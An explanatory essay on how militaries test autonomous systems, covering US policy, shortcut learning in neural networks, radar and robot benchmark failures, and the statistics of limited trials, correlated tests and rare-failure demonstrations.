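# Limited Testing and the Competence of Autonomous Military Systems

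## Military testing and the statistics it uses

Militaries test new equipment before putting it into service, and officials decide from the results whether troops may use it. A growing share of that equipment is autonomous. An autonomous system is a machine that can carry out, without outside control, a task people have delegated to it. This definition follows the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for US government test teams. Autonomy is the delegation, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a means of doing the delegated work, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Some autonomous systems follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, and others run on software that learned from examples.

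A hypothetical drone has the task of flying over an area and recognising any military vehicles there. It may fly in clear air, rain or fog, and the vehicles may be close or several kilometres away. They may stand in an open field or among trees, farm machinery and civilian trucks, which testers call clutter. The drone has succeeded in all 30 of its trials. A commander deciding how far to rely on that record should take into account that nobody was flying the drone.

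A drone pilot who sees an unclear image on the video feed can fly lower, wait for the cloud to pass, or ask a colleague. These corrections are not written into a specification, but every test of a piloted drone also tests the pilot's ability to make them. The pilot may also cope with a fault that the tester missed. Without a pilot, software has to take in the sensor data, work out what is going on, choose an action, carry it out, and start again. Military writers call this cycle the observe-orient-decide-act loop. The Department of Defense names the operator's absence from continuous control as a key challenge of testing autonomous systems, because the software must run the loop across a wide range of conditions and missions. The department also says that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

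Some autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can break off an attack. But the supervisor helps only if they notice an error in time, and the software may make many choices between their glances at the screen.

### Who tests, and for what

The American military divides testing into two kinds. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements. Engineers measure its performance, usually under controlled conditions, and change the design when they find faults. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its intended users by having people like them try it in realistic conditions.

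For the drone, a design requirement might be to recognise a particular tank at two kilometres in light rain. Developmental testers could check that on a range with a parked tank and a rain gauge. Operational testers would give the drone to a reconnaissance unit on exercise, facing opponents who drape nets over their vehicles and jam the drone's signals. A drone can pass the first kind of test and fail the second because its requirements didn't mention nets. A drone that falls slightly short of its specified range would fail the developmental test, but soldiers may still get good use out of it.

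The US military services carry out both developmental and operational tests, and two Pentagon offices oversee the testing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and assesses the risk of failure. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff the Pentagon cut sharply in 2025, oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes. Britain relies more on a contractor, QinetiQ, which runs many of the Ministry of Defence's test ranges under a long-term agreement. The British armed services also have their own units for operational trials, including the Royal Air Force's 41 Test and Evaluation Squadron.

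The two kinds of testing are less separate than they used to be. Traditionally, the manufacturer's own tests came first, followed by developmental and then operational testing, each as a separate stage. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense says these stages should overlap and continue after a system enters service. It also says testers should be involved when officials write the requirements. This was already the rule for all US systems, but the department says testers' part in this early work has often been minimal. Such neglect does more harm when the system is autonomous, because developers have to build the means of testing into the system itself.

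### What US policy requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, and most recently revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The first definition depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its owners intend, so people could disagree about how to classify a weapon that can select its own targets but whose owners say they will not let it.

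The testing rules cover both categories. Each system must go through verification and validation (roughly, checking that engineers built it to specification and that it suits its purpose), followed by realistic developmental and operational testing, and the work must include analysis of unanticipated behaviour. It should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as expected against opponents who adapt, and that it will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that its makers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After the first round of operational testing, the services must continue to collect data, test whether later changes damage critical safety features, and watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests.

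The label does determine which approvals a weapon needs. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are some supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect a ship or base against incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the testing rules.

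The Department of Defense directive sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate. Before development, the three officials check that plans exist for testing to a standard that fits the harm an unintended attack could do. Before fielding, they check that the tests "assess" performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, but the directive doesn't specify what results a system must achieve. It leaves the research and engineering office to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. This is defensible in a policy that covers everything from a torpedo to a swarm of quadcopters, but "sufficient confidence" has no fixed meaning until someone supplies a figure and a method for reaching it.

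The directive also applies only to weapons. If the example drone only takes pictures, the directive does not cover it, although the Department of Defense recommends in its guidebook that testers apply the same principles to every autonomous system.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September 2026. A new version may exist, but none appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, which White House officials would review before any publication.

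Outside writers most want to change the directive's definitions. CSIS's analysts would define a weapon system to include both the drone that delivers the explosive and the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. Testers would then have to evaluate a network as well as an aircraft, with many more possible failures. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

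### What makes these systems hard to test

The Pentagon published two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025. Both are advisory, and the department expects to revise them as the technology changes. The first, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), came out in February and covers the AI inside a system. It starts from the premise that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

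The difficulty comes mainly from machine learning, in which developers show a model many examples and correct it until its answers are acceptable. The department regards AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software, with the usual difficulties of testing, but nobody wrote the procedure that a learned model follows. An image classifier may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which generally have no plain meaning in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. An engineer can't predict how a drone will treat a tank under a net by looking up the parameter for "gun barrel" in its vision model, and has to test the drone by flying it over a tank under a net.

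A test result may not hold beyond the conditions of the test. One reason the Department of Defense gives is that model outputs are unpredictable in practice and sensitive to small changes in input. A model that recognises a tank under camouflage netting at noon could miss it at four o'clock, when the shadows have moved. Outputs also depend in complicated ways on the training examples, and developers often change the system's configuration during testing. The department concludes that all this undermines the ability of testers and executives "to generalize results from particular tests", which any decision to field a system requires.

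The guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September and covers the difficulties of testing the whole machine on its mission. The first difficulty the Department of Defense lists is bad requirements, which may be too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, "recognise military vehicles" is a poor requirement because it doesn't specify whether a burnt-out tank counts, or a pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the bed. Until someone decides, two testers can watch the same flight and disagree about whether the drone succeeded.

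It is also difficult to get enough test data and to make it realistic. For example, photographs of an adversary's newest vehicles in thick fog are hard to get. When a system has opaque components, testers do not know how it will perform in situations they have not tested. Methods for measuring how well people and autonomous systems work together are immature. This affects even a drone that only reports what it finds, because a soldier has to decide whether to believe the report.

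These lists are useful, but they group together problems that need different solutions. More flights would help with the unpredictability of a model's outputs, but flights over a dry range will not show what the drone does in fog, however many there are. Distinguishing these problems requires a few statistical terms.

### The basic vocabulary

In a *trial*, testers run the system once under recorded conditions and score the run as a success or a failure. For the drone, a trial is one flight over one scene, and it succeeds if the drone picks out the military vehicles there and flags nothing else. Recording the conditions matters as much as scoring the run, because testers lose most of what they could learn from a flight if they don't note the weather, range and clutter.

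What should count as a failure is partly a policy question. In the directive, the Department of Defense defines failure broadly. A weapon has failed if it does not perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, an operator's mistake, jamming, a decoy or an unexpected battlefield situation. Under this definition, a drone that mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one has failed, even if the decoy is convincing.

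The *operating space* is the set of all conditions in which the system is meant to work. The drone's operating space includes every combination of weather, range and clutter that its owners expect it to handle. Sandstorms are outside the operating space if the owners do not expect the drone to work in them.

Some of those conditions will occur far more often than others in real use, and the *mission mix* describes how often each one does. A unit in a desert and a unit on the North Sea coast could fly the same drone, with the same operating space, but have very different mission mixes.

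The *failure rate* is the probability that the system fails on a mission drawn from a stated mission mix. It depends on both the system and the mix, so a failure rate quoted without its mix is incomplete. Suppose the drone never fails in clear air and fails half the time in fog. The same drone has a failure rate of 1% if 2% of its missions are foggy, and 20% if 40% are. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside those the designers intended. A failure rate measures reliability under the conditions in the mix, so if the mix contains no sandstorms, the rate gives no information about how the system performs in them.

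Testers can't observe a system's true failure rate directly and have to estimate it from a handful of trials. A record without failures does not mean that the true rate is zero. One cautious way to report what the trials support is a *95% upper bound*, a failure rate calculated by a method that gives a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes the method. If a hundred teams each tested the same drone with their own 30 flights and calculated a bound, one would expect about 95 or more of the bounds to be at or above the true rate and the rest to be too low. No team could tell from its own results whether its bound was too low.

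The drone succeeded in all 30 test flights, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on its failure rate, provided each flight was an independent draw from the mission mix. Its perfect record is therefore compatible with failure on nearly one mission in ten.

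## Competence and success on tests

A drone that often fails in fog can still have a low failure rate if few of its missions are foggy. That rate is little use to a commander who has to send the drone out in fog. The commander needs to know the drone's *competence*, which means its stable ability to succeed across a stated operating space. If that space includes fog, this drone is not competent across it, even if its overall failure rate is low.

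The ability has to be stable because the commander will rely on it next month as well as today. The drone's owners have to state the operating space, or nobody can check the claim. They also have to say how rare failure must be in each condition, since no real system succeeds every time.

Repeated success on tests is evidence of competence, but a system can pass many tests without being competent. A drone that makes thirty good flights over a dry range in June could be reliable on that range but useless over a wet forest.

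Competence doesn't require general intelligence either. S. Kate Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. In automatic mode it checks criteria such as whether an object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. The gun can do nothing else, but it does this job very reliably. Devitt considers it safe because only weapons could meet the criteria. Whether that is true depends on what else is in the sky, since a friendly aircraft heading for the ship might meet some of them too.

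### The archer and the wind

Devitt separates skill from luck using an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits *because of* the skill. If a good archer's arrow is going to miss but a gust blows it into the bullseye, the shot is accurate but not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain the hit.

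Devitt applies the same idea to machines. A firefighting drone's drop is apt when the retardant lands on the fire because of "sophisticated programming, and comprehensive test and evaluation". The programming helps explain why the retardant hits the fire, but testing doesn't seem to. Testing can lead engineers to fix a fault, and it can show a commander that the drone has the skill, but it doesn't guide the retardant during the drop.

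More trials can solve the problem of gusts, because gusts blow from every side and an unskilled archer will soon miss. A steady wind is a worse problem because it can hide the same error on every shot. Suppose an archer always pulls to the left, on a range where the wind always blows from the left. The two errors cancel, and every arrow hits the bullseye. A thousand more arrows on that range would make the archer seem more skilled, but the archer would miss at an indoor competition, where there is no wind.

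### Learning the wrong cue

Machine learning systems often succeed on tests by relying on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position.

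The usual test would not have exposed this. Developers generally shuffle their examples and set some aside for testing, so the test pictures have the same accidental patterns as the training pictures. Two rules that agree on all of those pictures will get the same score.

Animals can also pass tests by using shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount how rats in a maze appeared to distinguish subtle colours, until researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint. Adapting a rule of thumb from animal psychology, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results equally well.

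The best-known example of a shortcut is a story about tanks that is probably not true. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army tried to train a neural network to recognise tanks in a forest. Researchers photographed the forest without tanks one day and with tanks on a later day. The network learned to sort these pictures, and it could also sort pictures it had not been trained on. Then the researchers took more photographs in the same forest, and the network failed to sort them. Eventually someone noticed that the tank pictures came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, which meant the network had learned to recognise shadows.

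*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many versions of this story, which differ on almost everything. In some, the tanks are in the cloudy pictures. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed, and another writer blamed the time of day. No version can be traced to a first-hand report.

The essay traces the story to Edward Fredkin, another computer scientist. In 2013 Fredkin recalled a talk, given about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. At the end of the talk he had suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. At about the time of the talk, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal remembered the project as working well enough for the Army to classify the final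 reports. The essay suggests that this was the work Fredkin heard about, which is plausible but unproven. The story changes so much with each telling that it is poor evidence that anything of the kind happened, though a failed search for a source can't rule it out.

The essay also argues that a modern network is less likely to make this mistake. Developers now adjust the brightness of images and alter them at random during training, and they often start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection. These are good reasons to doubt that sunshine would fool a modern network, but other cues could still mislead it.

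### A radar network that doesn't need the vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground through cloud and at night, and militaries want software that can identify vehicles in these images. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested such software mainly on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten vehicles, including the T-72 tank. The best neural networks score about 99% on it.

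Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out a large square in the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving a thin frame of ground around the edge. A network trained on these frames, which showed no vehicle, still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya had taken the modern precautions of pretraining the network on a large set of photographs, standardising the contrast of each image, and shifting and flipping the images during training.

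Shaya then ran the same experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. The table shows each network's accuracy as a percentage.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blacked out | Surroundings blacked out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

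Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of image. The MSTAR row therefore shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not that a network will use this information when the image also includes the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues tested this more directly in an earlier experiment, which Shaya cites. When they removed the background from the images given to a network trained on whole MSTAR images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%.

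The bottom row is also direct evidence. The networks were trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. The network given the full scene did worse than the one given only the vehicle and a little ground around it, so the extra background was misleading. But the better network still scored only 30.8%, compared with about 95% on the scenes it had trained on. The background explains part of this drop, but most of it must have some other cause.

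Researchers have known about the problem with MSTAR since 2004. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain that test scores do not normally reveal it because the backgrounds in the test images match those in the training images.

### Whether the reason matters

Under the definition above, a system that succeeds everywhere in its operating space is competent, even if it succeeds for a strange reason. A drone that recognised tanks by their tracks in the mud would be competent if every tank in the operating space left tracks and nothing else left similar ones. The reason still matters, because knowing it helps predict what the drone will do when a tank leaves no tracks or something else leaves similar ones. In war, an opponent who works out that the drone relies on tracks can create these conditions deliberately, by raking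 over real tracks or making false ones.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much testers need to know about a system's reasons. Devitt defends reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the process. On this view, people can test and trust a weapon without understanding how it makes each decision. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that testers cannot draw conclusions about untested situations from a black box, and should first get a model of what drives its decisions. The two positions can be reconciled, because a good record justifies trusting a system in the conditions that produced the record, while trusting it in other conditions requires some idea of how it works.

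Testers can apply part of that idea without examining the network's internals. Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Testers can check whether the drone meets a similar condition by removing the tank and seeing whether the drone still reports one.

Robotics researchers have run equivalent tests on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told a robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, then took the bottle away. The arm still reached for the usual place and grasped at the air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still fetched the salad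 dressing. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%.

A system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its competence. On LIBERO-PRO, most of the leading models scored zero or close to it when the researchers changed the task. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that the usual test software takes the instruction from a file name, which does not change when the task does. Some models may therefore have failed the new task because they were still given the old instruction. In a rerun with the correct instructions, one model's average success rate on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%, which is still poor.

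Singh and Kanjilal also built their own model, which works from a list of objects and their positions, and checked why it succeeded. It succeeded 96.5% of the time on one group of LIBERO tasks, but only 21.5% of the time when they shuffled the positions in the list and left the camera images unchanged. The robot was moving to the positions in its list rather than repeating a memorised movement. This result is much better evidence that the model's success was apt than another hundred successes would have been.

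### From a test record to competence

Anyone who infers competence from a test record relies on four premises, usually without writing them down:

1. There were enough trials.
2. The trials represent the operating space.
3. Each tested point stands for its cell, meaning the category of conditions it belongs to, such as "fog, long range".
4. The fielded system is the one that the testers tested.

The argument needs all four, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If there were too few trials, a good record may be luck. A drone that fails one mission in five has about a one-in-three chance of completing five missions without a failure.

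If the trials don't represent the conditions the system will face, an accurate record of its performance on the test range may not show how it will perform in war. Shaya's radar networks scored 83% to 89% on images taken from the same downward angle as their training images, but averaged 26% when the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away. Testers who flew only at the familiar angles would have seen only the higher scores.

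If a tested point does not represent its cell, the drone may recognise tanks through fog at three kilometres and at five but miss them at four. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017) warn in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system's good responses to two examples usually don't guarantee a good response to a case between them. They contrast this with ordinary engineering, where the strength of a steel bar changes predictably with its thickness, so engineers can test two thicknesses and estimate the strength of one in between.

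And if engineers change the software after the last flight, the record describes a drone that is no longer in service.

Shortcuts make these premises hard to check. Testers describe conditions in terms that make sense to people, such as weather, range and clutter, but the network may be using something not on the list. Grimm and colleagues give the example of a robot security guard whose makers define a person as a person-shaped blob on an infrared camera. A tester could try the robot on tall and short people, by day and by night, and never think to try it on someone holding a large sheet of cardboard.

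When all four premises are true, they support a claim about how often the system will fail, but they don't show that it will never fail.

### The comparison with licensing people

This standard may seem unreasonable because nobody applies it to people. A driving test takes less than an hour, usually on a few local roads, and someone who passes may then drive at night, in snow, and in unfamiliar cities. If that test is enough to let a teenager drive a two-tonne car, 30 perfect flights might seem enough to approve a drone.

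A driving licence depends on more than the driving test. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, list the candidate's age, a driving course and any previous licence history among the evidence. The licence is also limited, since it doesn't allow its holder to drive a bus. Tate and colleagues work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. They like the comparison with driving licences and want to license autonomous systems for particular missions in particular environments.

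Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), at the same institute, give a more fundamental reply in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*. They say that anyone who has survived to 18 has already shown an ability to get around in many complicated places. A recruit who can walk on asphalt doesn't need to be tested on sand and snow, because people have a general method of walking. Wojton and colleagues say that nobody can assume this of an autonomous system, and that "we need evidence".

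This is a good reply because it shows which premises the examiner can assume without testing them. The driving test contains very few trials and represents very little of the operating space. But the examiner already knows a lot about how human abilities carry over from one setting to another, partly from watching millions of earlier drivers who passed similar tests, so a short examination can settle the little that remains in doubt. The difference between people and machines is still one of degree, since people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who learns a chapter by rote and gets a better mark than a classmate who understands it.

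The reply dates from 2019, and general-purpose models have weakened it. A large model that has already done many kinds of work has a history something like the 18-year-old's, and testers would be wrong to ignore it. Singh and Kanjilal discuss ASPIRE, a system in which a leading language model writes and debugs a program for each robot task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE has come close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks, which most of the specialised robot models had failed. The comparison is uneven because ASPIRE practises on sample layouts first and gets richer sensor data, but the result is still evidence of an ability that carries over.

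A military usually fields an adapted version of a general model, and the general model's record may not carry over to it. Several of the robot models that grasped at remembered positions started from vision-language models with billions of parameters. Singh and Kanjilal's model has 0.21 billion parameters and much less general knowledge, but it handled moved objects far better after training on scenes in which almost everything had moved. Shaya tested a radar model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it drew more information from the background than the model that had started from ordinary photographs.

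Abilities that usually occur together in people may also not occur together in a model. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a robot model that performs just as well when testers reword its instructions but has trouble with objects in unfamiliar places. A person who understood every version of "put the bowl on the stove" would have no trouble if the bowl were at the other end of the table.

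Wojton and colleagues are still right that machines need evidence, but some of that evidence can now come from a model's work elsewhere. How much it counts depends on how similar that work was to the new task and how much the developers have changed the model since. It might count for a lot with a language model that plans a supply route, but it probably counts for very little with the drone's vision software after its developers have retrained it on a few thousand pictures of tanks.

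Devitt gives another reason to set a higher standard for the machine. An examiner who wrongly passes a driver puts one bad driver on the road, but wrongly approving a drone's software could put the same fault into thousands of drones.

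## Sampling error and the number of trials

The first premise behind a claim of competence is that there were enough trials, and it is the easiest to check because the arithmetic is exact. When testers try only some cases, the rate they observe can differ from the true rate. This difference is called *sampling error*.

### Records without a failure

Suppose the drone fails on a proportion p of its missions, and each test flight is an independent random draw from the mission mix. The drone succeeds on one flight with probability 1 − p, and on n flights in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A drone that fails 5% of the time would complete 30 clean flights about 21% of the time, so that result would not be surprising. If the drone failed 20% of the time, only about one in 800 series of 30 flights would be clean, so a clean record is good evidence against a failure rate that high.

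The 95% upper bound, u, is the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event. Setting (1 − u)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 flights, 0.05^(1/30) is about 0.905, which gives the drone's bound of 9.5%. For larger numbers of trials, the formula is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

Testers can also use the formula to find how many clean trials they need to show that the failure rate is below a given level. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, below 0.1% takes 2,995, and below 0.01% takes 29,956. At ten flights a day, the drone's testers would need a month to show a rate below 1%, about ten months for 0.1%, and more than eight years for 0.01%.

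These figures hold only if the trials are random draws from the missions the drone will fly. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts this kind of testing with debug testing, in which testers look for faults where they expect to find them. Debug testing may be a better way to improve software, but it gives no defensible estimate of how often the software will fail. If testers draw their flights from conditions unlike those of the drone's missions, the formula gives an exact bound on the failure rate in the test conditions rather than in the missions.

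### Records with some failures

The same reasoning works when some trials fail. Testers look for the failure rate at which a record at least this good would have a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. One failure in 30 flights raises the upper bound on the drone's failure rate from 9.5% to 14.9%, and two failures raise it to 19.5%. To support the 1% claim, a test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials instead of 299, and one that allows two needs 628.

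Testers often report a lower limit as well. If the drone failed three times in 30 flights, its observed failure rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. A commander might accept a drone that fails 2% of the time but refuse to use one that fails 27% of the time.

Small tests also reject good systems. Suppose the drone must succeed on more than 80% of its missions, and it really succeeds on 90%. Testers who accept a 5% risk of passing a drone that only manages 80% must require at least 28 successes in 30 flights. The good drone would reach that mark only 41% of the time. This is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when the difference is real. Raising the power to 80% takes about 83 flights. Comparing two drones with these success rates would take about 157 flights of each, because both results would contain sampling error.

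The US Army faced this problem when it tested the Longbow Apache attack helicopter against the older Apache. According to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), the planners wanted to detect a ten-percentage-point improvement in the chance of hitting a target, with a 10% risk of a false positive and a 10% risk of a false negative. That required about 325 opportunities to fire for each helicopter, and the Army ran a test of roughly that size. But the council found that large programmes often can't afford the calculated number of trials, and that officials then negotiate a test that is very likely to be substantially smaller.

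A system has to meet the same reliability requirement even when the test is smaller. The council considered a system that had to demonstrate 81% reliability, at only 80% confidence, in 50 trials. To have a 79% chance of passing, the system would need a true reliability of 88.5%. The council concluded that testers need "either large samples or modest goals in inference or both". Manufacturers therefore have as much reason as commanders to want a larger test, at least if their product is good.

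### Related trials

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but flights rarely are. Suppose testers save time by flying ten sorties and passing over ten scenes on each, and count every pass as a trial. Passes within a sortie share the same weather, light and any dirt on the lens, so if the drone misses a tank on the first pass, it is more likely to miss one on the second.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if trials in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. With m trials in each group, the total is worth about

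(number of trials) ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the drone's 100 passes are worth 100 ÷ 3.7, or about 27.

If all 100 passes succeeded, testers who ignored the correlation would report an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. Using 27 in the formula instead of 100 gives 10.5%. This correction is rough. A fuller model that gives each sortie its own failure rate produces a bound closer to 7%, still more than double 3%. The Army's calculation for the Longbow had the same weakness, because each mock battle contained several opportunities to fire and the formula treated them as independent.

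*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from chatbot tests. Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 test prompts. Treating the prompts as 328 independent trials gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, and in one of the four cases the model gave a harmful answer only about half the time. The published figures are not enough to calculate the failure rate per answer, which is the rate users experience.

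Kaur also warns against counting each move of an adaptive attacker as a separate trial. An expert who tries a hundred ways to fool a model, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial. By the same logic, if an opposing force spends a day learning how to fool the drone, the testers have run one trial of the drone against a learning opponent, however many times the drone flew over.

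Software failures tend to cluster for several reasons. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe systems that encounter a run of inputs they can't handle, as the drone might in a bank of fog. An early failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make later failures more likely, or the surroundings can become steadily harder to operate in. Resetting the software between flights would clear the corrupted state but wouldn't prevent failures caused by fog.

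### Repeated tests

Suppose a drone passes if it completes a set of 20 flights without a failure. A drone that fails on 5% of its flights has a 36% chance of passing. If its makers may try again after a failed set, up to three sets in all, the chance of at least one clean set rises to 74%. Anyone who sees only the clean set will think the drone is better than it is. The full record of three sets would contain, on average, three failures in 60 flights.

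A team can exclude failures more readily than successes without any dishonesty. Suppose a drone misses a tank, someone finds a loose cable, and the team agrees that the flight shouldn't count. Nobody would have looked for a loose cable if the drone had hit the tank. The National Research Council recommended that everyone agree before the test on what makes a trial invalid, partly because the people involved have different incentives.

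Even when testers keep every result, deciding when to stop after seeing the results can make an unreliable system more likely to pass. Suppose they plan 299 flights to support the claim that a drone fails less than 1% of the time, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 flights, the number needed when one failure is allowed. Either plan alone would pass a drone with a true failure rate of 1% about 5% of the time. Used one after the other, they would pass it 7.6% of the time.

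Evaluators of language models do something similar when they keep adding questions to a test and recalculating the score. In *Cer-Eval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that if they do this often enough, at least one wrong conclusion becomes almost certain. Evaluators can correct for this by using wider intervals that remain valid however often they recalculate. This requires few extra trials, because the number of trials depends mainly on the precision required. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many trials whether or not evaluators recalculate along the way. By also concentrating on the most informative questions, Wang and colleagues evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o to the same accuracy with 60% to 80% of the usual test data.

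Military testers could also save trials by using sequential tests, in which the results so far determine whether to continue. These need fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates. In 1998 the National Research Council recommended that the Pentagon consider using sequential tests more widely, but acknowledged that they are awkward to arrange when soldiers and ranges have to be booked in advance.

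### Averages

Even if testers run many independent trials honestly, reporting only the average can mislead, since many successes in clear air can hide frequent failures in fog.

The National Research Council found that evaluations of American operational tests concentrated on averages and percentages across all environments, which hid the effects of particular ones. Testers often wanted separate results for each environment but had too few trials to say much about them. If only ten of the drone's 30 flights without a failure were in fog, its failure rate in fog could still be as high as 26%. Dividing the flights among more conditions weakens the result for each.

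### The limits on showing rare failures

Engineers faced this problem in its most extreme form when computers began to fly airliners, because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by running a system until it failed. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure would be a very poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

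Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as engineers removed its first six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after engineers removed 23 faults. But later faults are rarer, so they take longer to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli found that testing would take only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in service if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. The drone's vision software handles many images a second, so its testers have no such advantage.

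*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running for as long again. A thousand hours without failure give even odds on the next thousand, so even odds on a billion hours require observing a billion hours without failure.

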